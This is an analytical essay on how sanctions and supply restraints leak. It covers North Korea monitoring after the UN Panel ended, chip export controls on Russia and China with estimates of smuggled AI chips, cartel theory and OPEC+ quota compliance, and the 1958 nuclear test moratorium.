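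The new team has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. It relies on public sources and on what its eleven governments choose to share, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify every media report it uses. It did, however, warn 35 countries before publishing and invite them to respond. North Korea calls the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). That label would have been less convincing if applied to the Panel, which had Russian and Chinese members. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the team's members urged the Council to bring the Panel back with the same strength and structure.

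However, no member of the team has a reason to protect Russia, and no outside state can veto its reports. States still impose penalties based on the team's findings, but only those that already support the sanctions. In October 2026, the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures against North Korea's cyber operations and labour exports, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

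### Did more leak through once the Panel was gone?

North Korea publishes no regular national accounts, so most outsiders use estimates from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. The figures below come from Reuters' *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025) and The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Estimated growth of North Korea's economy | The Panel |
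|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −0.2% | working |
| 2023 | 3.1% | working |
| 2024 | 3.7% | ended on 30 April |
| 2025 | 3.5% | gone |

Growth rose by 3.3 percentage points in the last full year of the Panel's work and by only 0.6 points in the year it ended, then fell slightly. The recovery therefore began before the veto. The estimates are also rough, so a difference of half a point between two years means very little. The Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* explains that the Bank uses intelligence and foreign trade data, among other sources, and that some specialists find its results too optimistic.

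Trade data are also inconclusive. The Bank reports that trade with China grew in 2025, but some of that trade is legal, and customs statistics omit smuggled coal. The Panel's removal could do little further damage to the oil cap, because North Korea had probably exceeded it in each of the six years before the veto, while the Panel was still monitoring compliance.

The best evidence that leakage increased comes from arms and labour. A Bank of Korea official told reporters that weapons exports had stimulated North Korean manufacturing in 2025 and that money from troops and workers abroad had added to national income, according to NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*. Yet the arms trade with Russia was under way before the Panel closed, and Russia would have wanted the workers in any case. The war in Ukraine probably caused both the veto and most of the extra leakage.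 The veto clearly ended the regular public count of oil and coal, which would have shown whether leakage rose after April 2024.

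## Export controls on chips for Russia and China since 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and ten other governments banned exports to Russia of electronics and machinery with military uses. That October, the United States also began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The UN has backed neither embargo. Customs data show almost month by month how Russia's trade was rerouted. Smuggled AI chips are much harder to count. The United States has also loosened its rules on AI chip sales to China more than once.

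### How fast Russia found new suppliers

The coalition's Common High Priority (CHP) list names 50 types of goods in six tiers. Tier 1 covers integrated circuits, which Russia needs for guided weapons and does not make. Lower tiers include radio parts, bearings and computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up the sales to Russia that other countries reported.

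Russia's imports of listed goods fell to well under half their pre-invasion average. By late 2022, within about ten months of the invasion, sales from China had recovered enough to end Russia's isolation. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to around 75 percent. But total imports of these goods have not returned to their pre-war level, although Russia's arms factories need more of them than before.

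*Watching Trade from Space*, a 2026 study that estimates port traffic from satellite images, finds that goods arriving in Russia shifted from the Baltic to the Pacific coast. This supports the customs figures with evidence that does not depend on customs declarations.

Different goods reached Russia through different countries. Hong Kong became the main source of Tier 1 chips, many of them probably Western ones resold at a mark-up, but it sold Russia less than the Netherlands alone had before. Bearings and optical parts came through Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and Russia's imports of these probably fell very little. The United Arab Emirates supplied roughly 5 percent of Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023 but publishes no product-level data, so the customs figures understate evasion. Ukraine still regularly finds Western components in Russian weapons.

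### What Russia pays

In the tracker's next edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimated that Russia paid China prices about 300 percent higher than China's other customers paid in 2025. Compared with world prices, Russia's premium across all its suppliers was below 50 percent for most of the war. Both estimates can be true if China sells these goods cheaply to everyone else. Russia also paid China a premium before the invasion, perhaps because it bought better goods or smaller quantities, so the embargo did not cause all of the 2025 premium.

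The change in prices since 2021 is a better guide to what the embargo costs. A Bank of Finland study, summarised in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026), found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024 but only 9 percent for other buyers. Russia's prices therefore rose about 72 percent relative to those of other buyers.

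Trade values can hide a fall in volume. Between 2021 and 2024, Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 percent in dollars but fell by 13 percent in volume, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Each bearing cost about twice as much in 2024 as in 2021.

### Threats to banks

In December 2023 the United States authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. The effect was clearest in India. In a typical month of 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million of Tier 3.A goods, such as electronic components and navigation equipment. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the American deputy treasury secretary reportedly sent Indian banks a letter containing a barely disguised threat. Sales reached $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September.

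The 95 percent drop came about two months after the letter, possibly because traders were completing existing orders. Risinger and colleagues think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade may also have contributed. Malaysia's sales also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. Some trade may have moved to Thailand, whose sales hit a record $32 million in February 2025, but that was less than a quarter of India's peak.

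Conduit governments rarely acted without such pressure, according to *A game of cat and mouse*, a report by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Russia's total imports of restricted industrial goods also fell, from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024, with tenfold falls in some categories, according to *Tightening loopholes*, The Insider's analysis of customs data. New routes appeared through Gabon and Haiti, among other places.

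The American threat's effect on China is less clear. If it had frightened Chinese sellers, they should have charged Russia more for the risk, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium after December 2023. The threat worked best on countries that supplied a small part of Russia's needs and had much more to lose in Western markets.

### Chips designed to fall under the limit

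Most AI developers use chips from the American company Nvidia. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to China, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). The general rule that followed in October covered only chips that met several technical conditions at once, so a new chip that failed any one of them was exempt. Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same chips with slower data connections.

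The United States took a year to close this gap with its October 2023 rule, which covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits, and China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States stopped those sales in April 2025. The rules had allowed all of these sales, much as the sanctions on Iran had allowed Turkish gold.

The United States could restrict AI chips largely on its own because American companies design them, but it needed allies to restrict the machines that make chips. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own export rules, and the Dutch company ASML has withheld its most advanced machines from China, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

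### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power, in H100 equivalents, smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It compares its result with earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and by the analyst Aqib Zakaria.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
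| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent. If investigators have found 200,000 smuggled chips, the total is 250,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch's central assumption of 25 percent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no closer comparison was available.

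It is also unclear how many of the known chips reached China. Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine tenths of them in two cases. Prosecutors in the first case say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, but the prosecutors trace only $510 million of it to China. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them, and the remaining 50,000 or so may be in China or elsewhere.

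Epoch's other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. Journalists' reports suggest that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which gives a range of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data, a more independent check, are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

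The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The patterns do not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in data centres abroad, and training on those chips would presumably leave the same patterns.

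### Washington relaxes its own embargo

The April 2025 ban on the H20 lasted three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July, by one newspaper's count. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The following month the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States.

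Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that by May 2026 US officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies under this exemption. But no H200s had arrived because buyers had held back, following guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A limited number entered China in August under Chinese import licences.

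Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the sales, because the chips would have cost $15 billion even at $25,000 each, roughly the price of the older H100 in Epoch's list of cases. Kessler's statement also rules out large deliveries before July.

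Iraq, too, had at first refused an exemption that the Security Council offered it. China's reason was different. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. An embargo that survives because China declines the chips is not very secure, since Beijing could change its mind at any time.

In May 2025 the Trump administration also left a gap in the controls by announcing that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule it had inherited, and Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggled chips 22 percent.

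A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), data centres anywhere now need an American licence for advanced chips if they provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need one. Existing operators have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers. At the start of December, the policy of reviewing H200 exports case by case was still in place, Nvidia was not shipping any, and the rental rule was too new to judge. Some in the industry expect smaller operators to smuggle their chips into China rather than look for other customers.

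### Prosecutions and dummy servers

American prosecutors have brought several large cases, usually long after the alleged shipments. In August 2025 they charged two people in California over shipments that had allegedly begun in October 2022, the month of the first rule. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of a California server company over more than $300 million of equipment that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), which describes both cases, notes that investigators had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records. The dates of charges somewhat overstate how long detection takes. In the Supermicro case, for example, officials had put a hold on shipments to the suspected front company long before the indictment.

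There have been few inspections. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers worldwide, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia. When an officer visited a warehouse in the region that December to check a company's servers, the staff allegedly showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

No published measurement shows that smuggling fell after these cases. Epoch AI estimates that about 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, but most of the big prosecutions came later, and the H20 ban had made smuggling more profitable. The 22 percent estimate for 2026 suggests that smuggling remained large. India's customs data showed a result within two months of the American letter, but there is no comparable monthly series for China.

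### Why some products leak more than others

Crude oil is the easiest of these goods to reroute. In the year after the coalition's December 2022 oil embargo, Russia's seaborne crude exports to coalition countries fell by about 91 percent, but other buyers bought so much more that the total hardly changed, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). The paper assumes in its model that specialised machinery is much harder to redirect, but does not estimate the difficulty directly.

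Machine tools are a partial exception. Russia bought most of its CNC machines from coalition countries before the war, yet this is the only tier in which its imports have since grown. China makes such machines and charges Russia about four times what it charges other customers. The number of willing suppliers therefore seems to matter more than the product's complexity.

| Product | Other sources | Result so far |
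|---|---|---|
| Static converters, a common electrical part | China | China replaced nearly all coalition supplies by 2023 |
| CNC machine tools | China, at about four times its usual price | Russia's imports rose |
| Tier 1 integrated circuits | mainly resale through Hong Kong | Hong Kong supplies less than the Netherlands alone did |
| Advanced AI chips | smugglers | perhaps a third of China's computing power |
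| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | none | no delivery to China has come to light |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and ASML is the only company that sells them. Having one dominant maker is not enough to stop leakage. Nvidia dominates AI chips, but its chips pass through server makers, brokers and cloud companies, and they work without further help from Nvidia. ASML sells far fewer machines, to a handful of chipmakers, and its engineers install and service them, so a missing machine would be noticed and a stolen one would be hard to keep running. This bottleneck is why some proposals for an AI pause would halt chip production.

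China's limited output of AI chips is consistent with a tight embargo on equipment. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The low output is only indirect evidence, because Huawei is also short of foreign memory chips.

An EUV machine or its main parts in a Chinese factory would show that the equipment embargo had leaked. So would a used machine that its registered owner could not account for. A sudden rise in China's output of the most advanced chips would be harder to interpret, because China could have obtained ASML's machines, built its own, or found a way to get more from older equipment.

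## OPEC quotas and the theory of cartels

The chip embargoes cut Russia and China off from goods they want. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) restricts its own members, which agree to raise the price of oil by holding back some they could sell. Its quotas are therefore closer to a suspension than to an embargo, although they limit production rather than stop it. Companies that form a cartel make the same kind of agreement, and economists have records of hundreds of these cartels, so they know a fair amount about how long such agreements last and what ends them.

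### How members catch a cheat

The basic repeated game does not explain how members discover a breach. George Stigler argued in 1964 that detecting breaches was a cartel's central problem, because a member can offer its customers secret discounts. The other members notice only that they are losing business, which can also happen when no one is cheating.

Suppose each of ten honest firms in a cartel has 100 customers, and each customer has a one in ten chance of changing supplier in a normal year. Each firm then loses about 10 customers a year, give or take 3. A cheating firm that lures 3 extra customers from each of them gains 30, while each honest firm loses about 13 and may blame chance. If the ten firms pool their records, they find about 130 lost customers where they expected 100, give or take 9 or 10. Chance alone would very rarely produce that gap, so cartels have good reason to share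 their sales figures.

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a harder case, in which members see only the market price. A low price may mean that somebody has overproduced or that demand has fallen. In their model, the members agree in advance that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete freely for a while and then go back to cooperating.

With the earlier payoffs, each member earns 10 a month when all cooperate, 15 when it cheats and 5 once cooperation fails. Suppose the price falls below the agreed level in 10 percent of months when everyone is honest and in 50 percent when one member cheats, and each fall triggers a four-month price war. Honest members then cooperate for ten months on average between wars and earn about 8.6 a month over the whole cycle, so each loses about 14 in a war compared with that average. A month of cheating gains a member 5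 but makes a war 40 percentage points more likely, an expected loss of 5.7. Very patient members therefore stay honest. If wars lasted three months, the expected loss would be only 4.6, and they would cheat.

No member cheats in the four-month version, but the members still spend two months in every seven in a price war. They can work out that weak demand must have caused the low price. But if they didn't respond with a price war, a member could cheat and expect no punishment.

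Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986) assumed that members can see everything, and found that the temptation to cheat is strongest in a boom. Suppose two firms share a profit of 10 a month, and either can take all of it for one month by undercutting the other. A cheat would gain 5 but lose future cooperation worth, say, 8, so both stay honest. In a boom month the profit doubles to 20, and cheating would gain 10. Future cooperation is still worth only 8, because next month will probably be ordinary. The firms can save the cartel by lowering their price until the month's profit is 16 and a cheat would gain no more than 8, though an outsider might mistake the lower price for a price war.

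That result depends on booms being brief. High demand usually lasts for a while, which makes future cooperation more valuable too. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain in *What Determines Cartel Success* that when demand persists in this way, cartels come under most strain in a slump.

### How long cartels last, and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow's survey covers several large samples of cartels, with average durations ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. The table's last row comes from that study and the others from the survey.

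| Sample | Average life | Share that ended through cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 3.8 years | 44%, including open disagreements |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 7.3 years | 33%, including open disagreements |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 3.7 years, or 8.3 counting those that the Second World War cut short | 24%, including open disagreements |
| 50 cartels in 19 industries, from case studies | 14 years | under 10% |
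| 81 convicted international cartels, since 1990 | 8.1 years | 7% |

Secret cheating, Stigler's main concern, seems to have ended few cartels. In the 19 industries, new competitors broke up just over a third of the cartels, and disputes over shares and terms broke up about a quarter. Members often knew about cheating and tolerated it. American sugar refiners, for example, had an institute where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. When a breach was proven, the other refiners generally ignored it or matched it, except in the South.

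The evidence also counts against the idea that cartels routinely keep order through price wars. Among the 81 convicted cartels, those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up. About a third had a scheme for compensating members, and these were significantly less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less than its own, with the purchase made the following year. These findings don't prove that compensation saves cartels or that retaliation destroys them, because a cartel already in trouble has more breaches to punish.

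Members close to bankruptcy made a cartel less stable, but changes in market interest rates had no clear effect. This fits the earlier point that discount factors reflect more than interest rates.

All these figures are skewed because they cover only cartels that were discovered. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels ever discovered at 10 to 33 percent. Prosecutors are likely to miss a cartel that falls apart within months, which makes the average life look too long. But government action ended almost 80 percent of the convicted cartels, and some of those would otherwise have lasted longer. The best-hidden cartels are missing altogether, so it is hard to say whether the average is too high or too low.

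Prosecution can also obscure why a cartel broke up. Under amnesty rules, the first member to confess may escape punishment, so a company that wants to leave a failing cartel has a reason to report it. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, which no longer had much effect on prices. It did not mention a more profitable cartel in methylglucamine. In the statistics, the methionine cartel counts as ended by the authorities, but competition from Monsanto had already made it nearly worthless.

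### OPEC's quotas since 1982

Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their samples because governments have political aims as well as commercial ones. OPEC has lasted far longer than most company cartels. Five countries founded it in 1960, but it assigned its first formal quotas only in 1982. It sets them by consensus, so any member can block a change.

For the first few years, Saudi Arabia supported the price by cutting its output while other members produced too much. It pumped nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1980 and less than 4 million in 1985. Late that year it stopped holding back output to support the price and began to win back customers, and the price of oil roughly halved between 1985 and 1986. This hurt the members that had overproduced, but Saudi Arabia's oil income also fell because its extra sales did not make up for the lower price.

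The political scientist Jeff Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), measured how well OPEC members kept to their quotas from 1982 to 2009. He used American government estimates of production, because a country that overproduces has a reason to misreport. The nine principal members together exceeded their quotas in 96 percent of months, by an average of 10 percent. The excess came to 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya's output in 2009.

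Algeria exceeded its quota in every month. Iran had the best record but still overproduced in 72 percent of months, and Saudi Arabia did so in 82 percent. When a country stayed within its quota, it was often because of a strike or an accident. Colgan mentions another estimate, for a different period, in which the average excess was only 4 percent.

A 10 percent excess could mean that the quotas achieved almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on how much the members would have produced without them, which nobody observed. An average excess of 1.8 million barrels a day implies quotas of about 18 million and output of 19.8 million. If the members would have produced 20 million without the agreement, the quotas required a cut of 2 million, and 90 percent of it leaked. If they would have produced 25 million, the required cut was 7 million, and only about 26 percent of it leaked.

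### Does OPEC hold back any oil?

Colgan therefore looked for other signs of restraint. Countries' output grew about as fast after they joined OPEC as before. Changes in quotas explained less than 2 percent of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' production. He also compared how quickly 42 countries used up their oil reserves between 1980 and 2010. OPEC members used theirs up more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for factors such as reserves per person and the risk to investors. Even if all the remaining difference was deliberate, members other than Saudi Arabia were holding back only about 2 percent of the world's oil in 2009.

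Michael Levi, who reviewed the paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that OPEC might expect cheating and set its quotas low to allow for it. Colgan accepts this point, which weakens the evidence from his count of violations but not his finding that output hardly follows the quotas. Levi also stressed that Colgan does not deny Saudi Arabia's power to raise the price by itself. Colgan's own figures provide some tentative evidence of such power. Saudi Arabia used up its reserves more slowly than his model predicts, by more than twice the margin of the other members, but the result falls just short of statistical significance.

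The best evidence that OPEC restrains output comes from data on individual oil fields. In a competitive market, the oil that is cheapest to extract is produced first. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) uses field data from 1970 to 2014 to measure how far actual production departed from that order. It attributes between $105 billion and $163 billion in extra production costs to OPEC's market power, because expensive fields outside OPEC produced oil that cheaper ones could have supplied.

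This contradicts Colgan less than it seems to, because some members may limit production for their own reasons, regardless of their quotas. Saudi Arabia has enough oil to move the price, and it profits from a higher price even if no other member cuts production. The quotas probably had little effect for most of this period.

### OPEC+ and the price war of March 2020

In late 2016 OPEC formed a larger group, OPEC+, with Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers. The group assesses each country's compliance using several outside estimates of its output, such as those from trade publications and consultancies, rather than the country's own figures. The estimates appear monthly, so overproduction can be detected within weeks.

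The group's worst breakdown came from an open dispute rather than secret cheating. In early March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand for oil, Saudi Arabia proposed further cuts and Russia refused. Saudi Arabia then offered its customers large discounts and prepared to raise output. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell by about a quarter in one day. On 12 April the two countries and their partners agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, the group's largest cut up to then.

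The quarrel between Saudi Arabia and Russia broke out in a slump, which the later version of the boom model predicts but the original does not. It also resembles the bargaining disputes that ended about a quarter of the cartels in the case studies. The price war lasted only about five weeks, but the collapse in demand may have done as much as Saudi pressure to bring Russia back to the agreement.

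### Paying back the excess

OPEC+ asks members that overproduce to submit a compensation schedule, a plan to produce less than their quota in later months, instead of fining them. In January 2026 Iraq, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Oman promised to make up for everything they had overproduced since January 2024. *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June* (Gnana, 2026) reports that their combined cuts were to rise from 267,000 barrels a day in December to 829,000 in June. Kazakhstan had promised 669,000 of the June total, and Iraq, a frequent overproducer, had promised 100,000.

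Kazakhstan's plan was not very credible. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) gives its required production for March as 1.569 million barrels a day and its promised compensation cut as 569,000. Kazakhstan would therefore have had to produce only 1 million barrels a day, 43 percent less than in November. A consortium led by the American company Chevron had recently expanded the country's Tengiz field, and in October 2025 Kazakhstan's energy minister had admitted that the country could not yet fully meet its schedule.

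Output then fell by about 230,000 barrels a day in December, but only because of a drone attack on an export terminal and bad weather in the Black Sea, according to OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026). By early February, when January was already over, Kazakhstan had raised its compensation figure for that month from 279,000 to 503,000 barrels a day. It seems to have counted oil it had been unable to export toward its compensation cuts.

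News reports sometimes exaggerate these schedules by adding up monthly rates. Fakti's *OPEC+ countries will compensate for 3.797 million barrels per day* (2026) gets its headline figure by adding the rates for March, April, May and June, which average about 950,000 barrels a day. Kazakhstan's total for January to June in Shafaq News' *OPEC* (2026), 3.488 million barrels a day, is also a sum of monthly rates. The actual volume is about 105 million barrels, or 67 days of the country's permitted production.

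Compensation in OPEC+ is weaker than it was in the citric acid cartel. A citric acid producer that exceeded its quota had to buy from a rival, so the rival gained a sale and could check that the payment had arrived. An OPEC+ country that exceeds its quota only makes another promise about its own output, and it can postpone the largest cuts to the end of the schedule.

### Higher quotas and the loss of the Emirates

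In April 2025 eight OPEC+ countries began to raise their quotas. By that September they had reversed a cut of 2.2 million barrels a day, a year ahead of plan, according to Fakti's *OPEC+ freezes oil production quotas in December* (2026). They then began to reverse a second cut, of 1.65 million barrels a day. Lee's *OPEC+ to Increase Output by 188,000 bpd in September* (2026) reports that they finished in September 2026 with a last increase of 188,000 barrels a day. A third cut, of about 2 million barrels a day, covers most of OPEC+ until the end of 2026. Raising a quota has much the same effect as granting an exemption, because oil that would have counted as excess becomes legal.

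In 2026, war limited production far more than any quota did. The conflict between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and OPEC's output fell 27 percent in March to 20.79 million barrels a day. In November, most of the countries that set the monthly quotas were still producing well below them, according to UA.News' *OPEC+ to keep December oil production targets unchanged* (2026). A country that cannot export its oil stays within its quota even if it would rather exceed it, so compliance figures for 2026 are weak evidence of how well the agreement works.

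The United Arab Emirates left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, with two months of its compensation schedule still to run. It had been an OPEC member since 1967 and held about 14 percent of the group's capacity, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). In its official statement, reproduced in Qazinform's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC & OPEC+* (2026), it spoke of its "even greater sacrifices for the benefit of all".

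The Emirates had reason to complain about their quota. They planned to have the capacity to produce 5 million barrels a day by 2027, according to Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE’s exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026), but their quota in March was 3.411 million, which would have left nearly a third of that capacity idle. If they produced 5 million instead, the price would have to fall by 32 percent before they earned less than they did under the quota. The extra 1.6 million barrels would add less than 2 percent to the world's supply and would probably not lower the price that much unless Saudi Arabia retaliated.

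The war may also have made it safe to leave, since Saudi Arabia could hardly flood the market while the strait was closed. Something similar happened in the bromine cartel when the First World War began. The American company Dow realised that its German partners could not punish it because they could no longer export from Europe, so it began selling in regions the agreement reserved for them. However, the Emirates gave other reasons for leaving, and their dispute with Saudi Arabia over quotas was older than the war.

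Iraq may be the next member to leave. OPEC+ hired consultants to assess how much each member can produce, as a basis for the 2027 quotas. They put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considers this too low and has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise. Kazakhstan also disputes its figure. Members have good reason to argue for higher figures, because OPEC+ calculates cuts from these baselines. With a 10 percent cut, a baseline of 4.9 million gives a quota of 4.41 million, while a baseline of 5.4 million gives 4.86 million.

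Accounts of the group's meeting on 29 November differ. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that members failed to agree after Iraq held up the assessment. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) reports that ministers approved the assessment as the reference for 2027. The accounts are compatible because some members secured further talks with the consultants, to run until the end of March. OPEC+ published no quotas for 2027, though delegates said the existing ones would stay in place for the first quarter. Ministers are due to decide on later quotas by June.

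### Costs, prices and punishment

Countries that impose an embargo lose some trade, but the target bears most of the harm. Under a quota, the members give up their own sales, and a member that spends billions on new wells loses more each year by complying. Kazakhstan, the Emirates and Iraq all clashed with other members over oil they could produce, or said they could. A cartel's leader therefore has to renegotiate quotas repeatedly, even if every member is honest.

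A cartel also differs from an embargo in that every seller gets the higher price, including those that never joined, while an embargo's premium goes to whoever supplies the target. According to Colgan, OPEC produced 41 percent of the world's oil in 2009. In June 2026 the US Energy Information Administration estimated that losing the Emirates could reduce OPEC's share of global crude output from 35 to 31 percent, as Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) reports. The 2009 figure may count more kinds of oil, so the true decline may be smaller than it looks.

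When an OPEC+ member exceeds its oil quota, the price falls for everyone. In theory this exposes the breach, but one member's excess is usually too small to notice in the price. In November 2025 Kazakhstan produced roughly 200,000 barrels a day more than its quota, or about 0.2 percent of world supply, and oil prices move by more than 0.2 percent on most days. OPEC+ knows who is cheating because outsiders track tankers and pipeline flows. Researchers traced oil to South Africa and North Korea in the same way.

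Saudi Arabia can punish overproduction without anyone's permission, whereas a single veto can stop the UN Security Council from acting. But a price war hurts every producer, including those that kept to their quotas. When India was supplying Russia in 2024, the United States could single it out by threatening its banks. Saudi Arabia cannot lower the price for Kazakhstan alone, which may be why it has tolerated years of overproduction and rarely started a price war.

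OPEC's founders took the idea for OPEC from Texas regulators, who could enforce quotas by law. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University reports that these regulators made Texas producers cut their output from 76 percent of the state's capacity in 1951 to 27 percent in the early 1960s. Oil companies could not move their Texas wells out of the regulators' jurisdiction, but the United Arab Emirates could leave OPEC within days of announcing its departure.

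## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 and the 2010 airspace closure

Unlike OPEC's members, which limited their oil production but never stopped it, the only three countries that had tested nuclear weapons stopped testing altogether in late 1958, and none resumed for 34 months. In April 2010, European authorities stopped most of the continent's air traffic for about six days because of volcanic ash. Both suspensions began at short notice. The test moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing after months of preparation, and the airspace closure ended when regulators changed the rule that had grounded the aircraft.

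### Stopping without a treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents. Fallout from the tests increasingly alarmed the public. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on Washington to do the same.

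President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could verify that other countries had stopped testing. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, as long as the Soviet Union did not test. All three countries then held a last round of tests before stopping.

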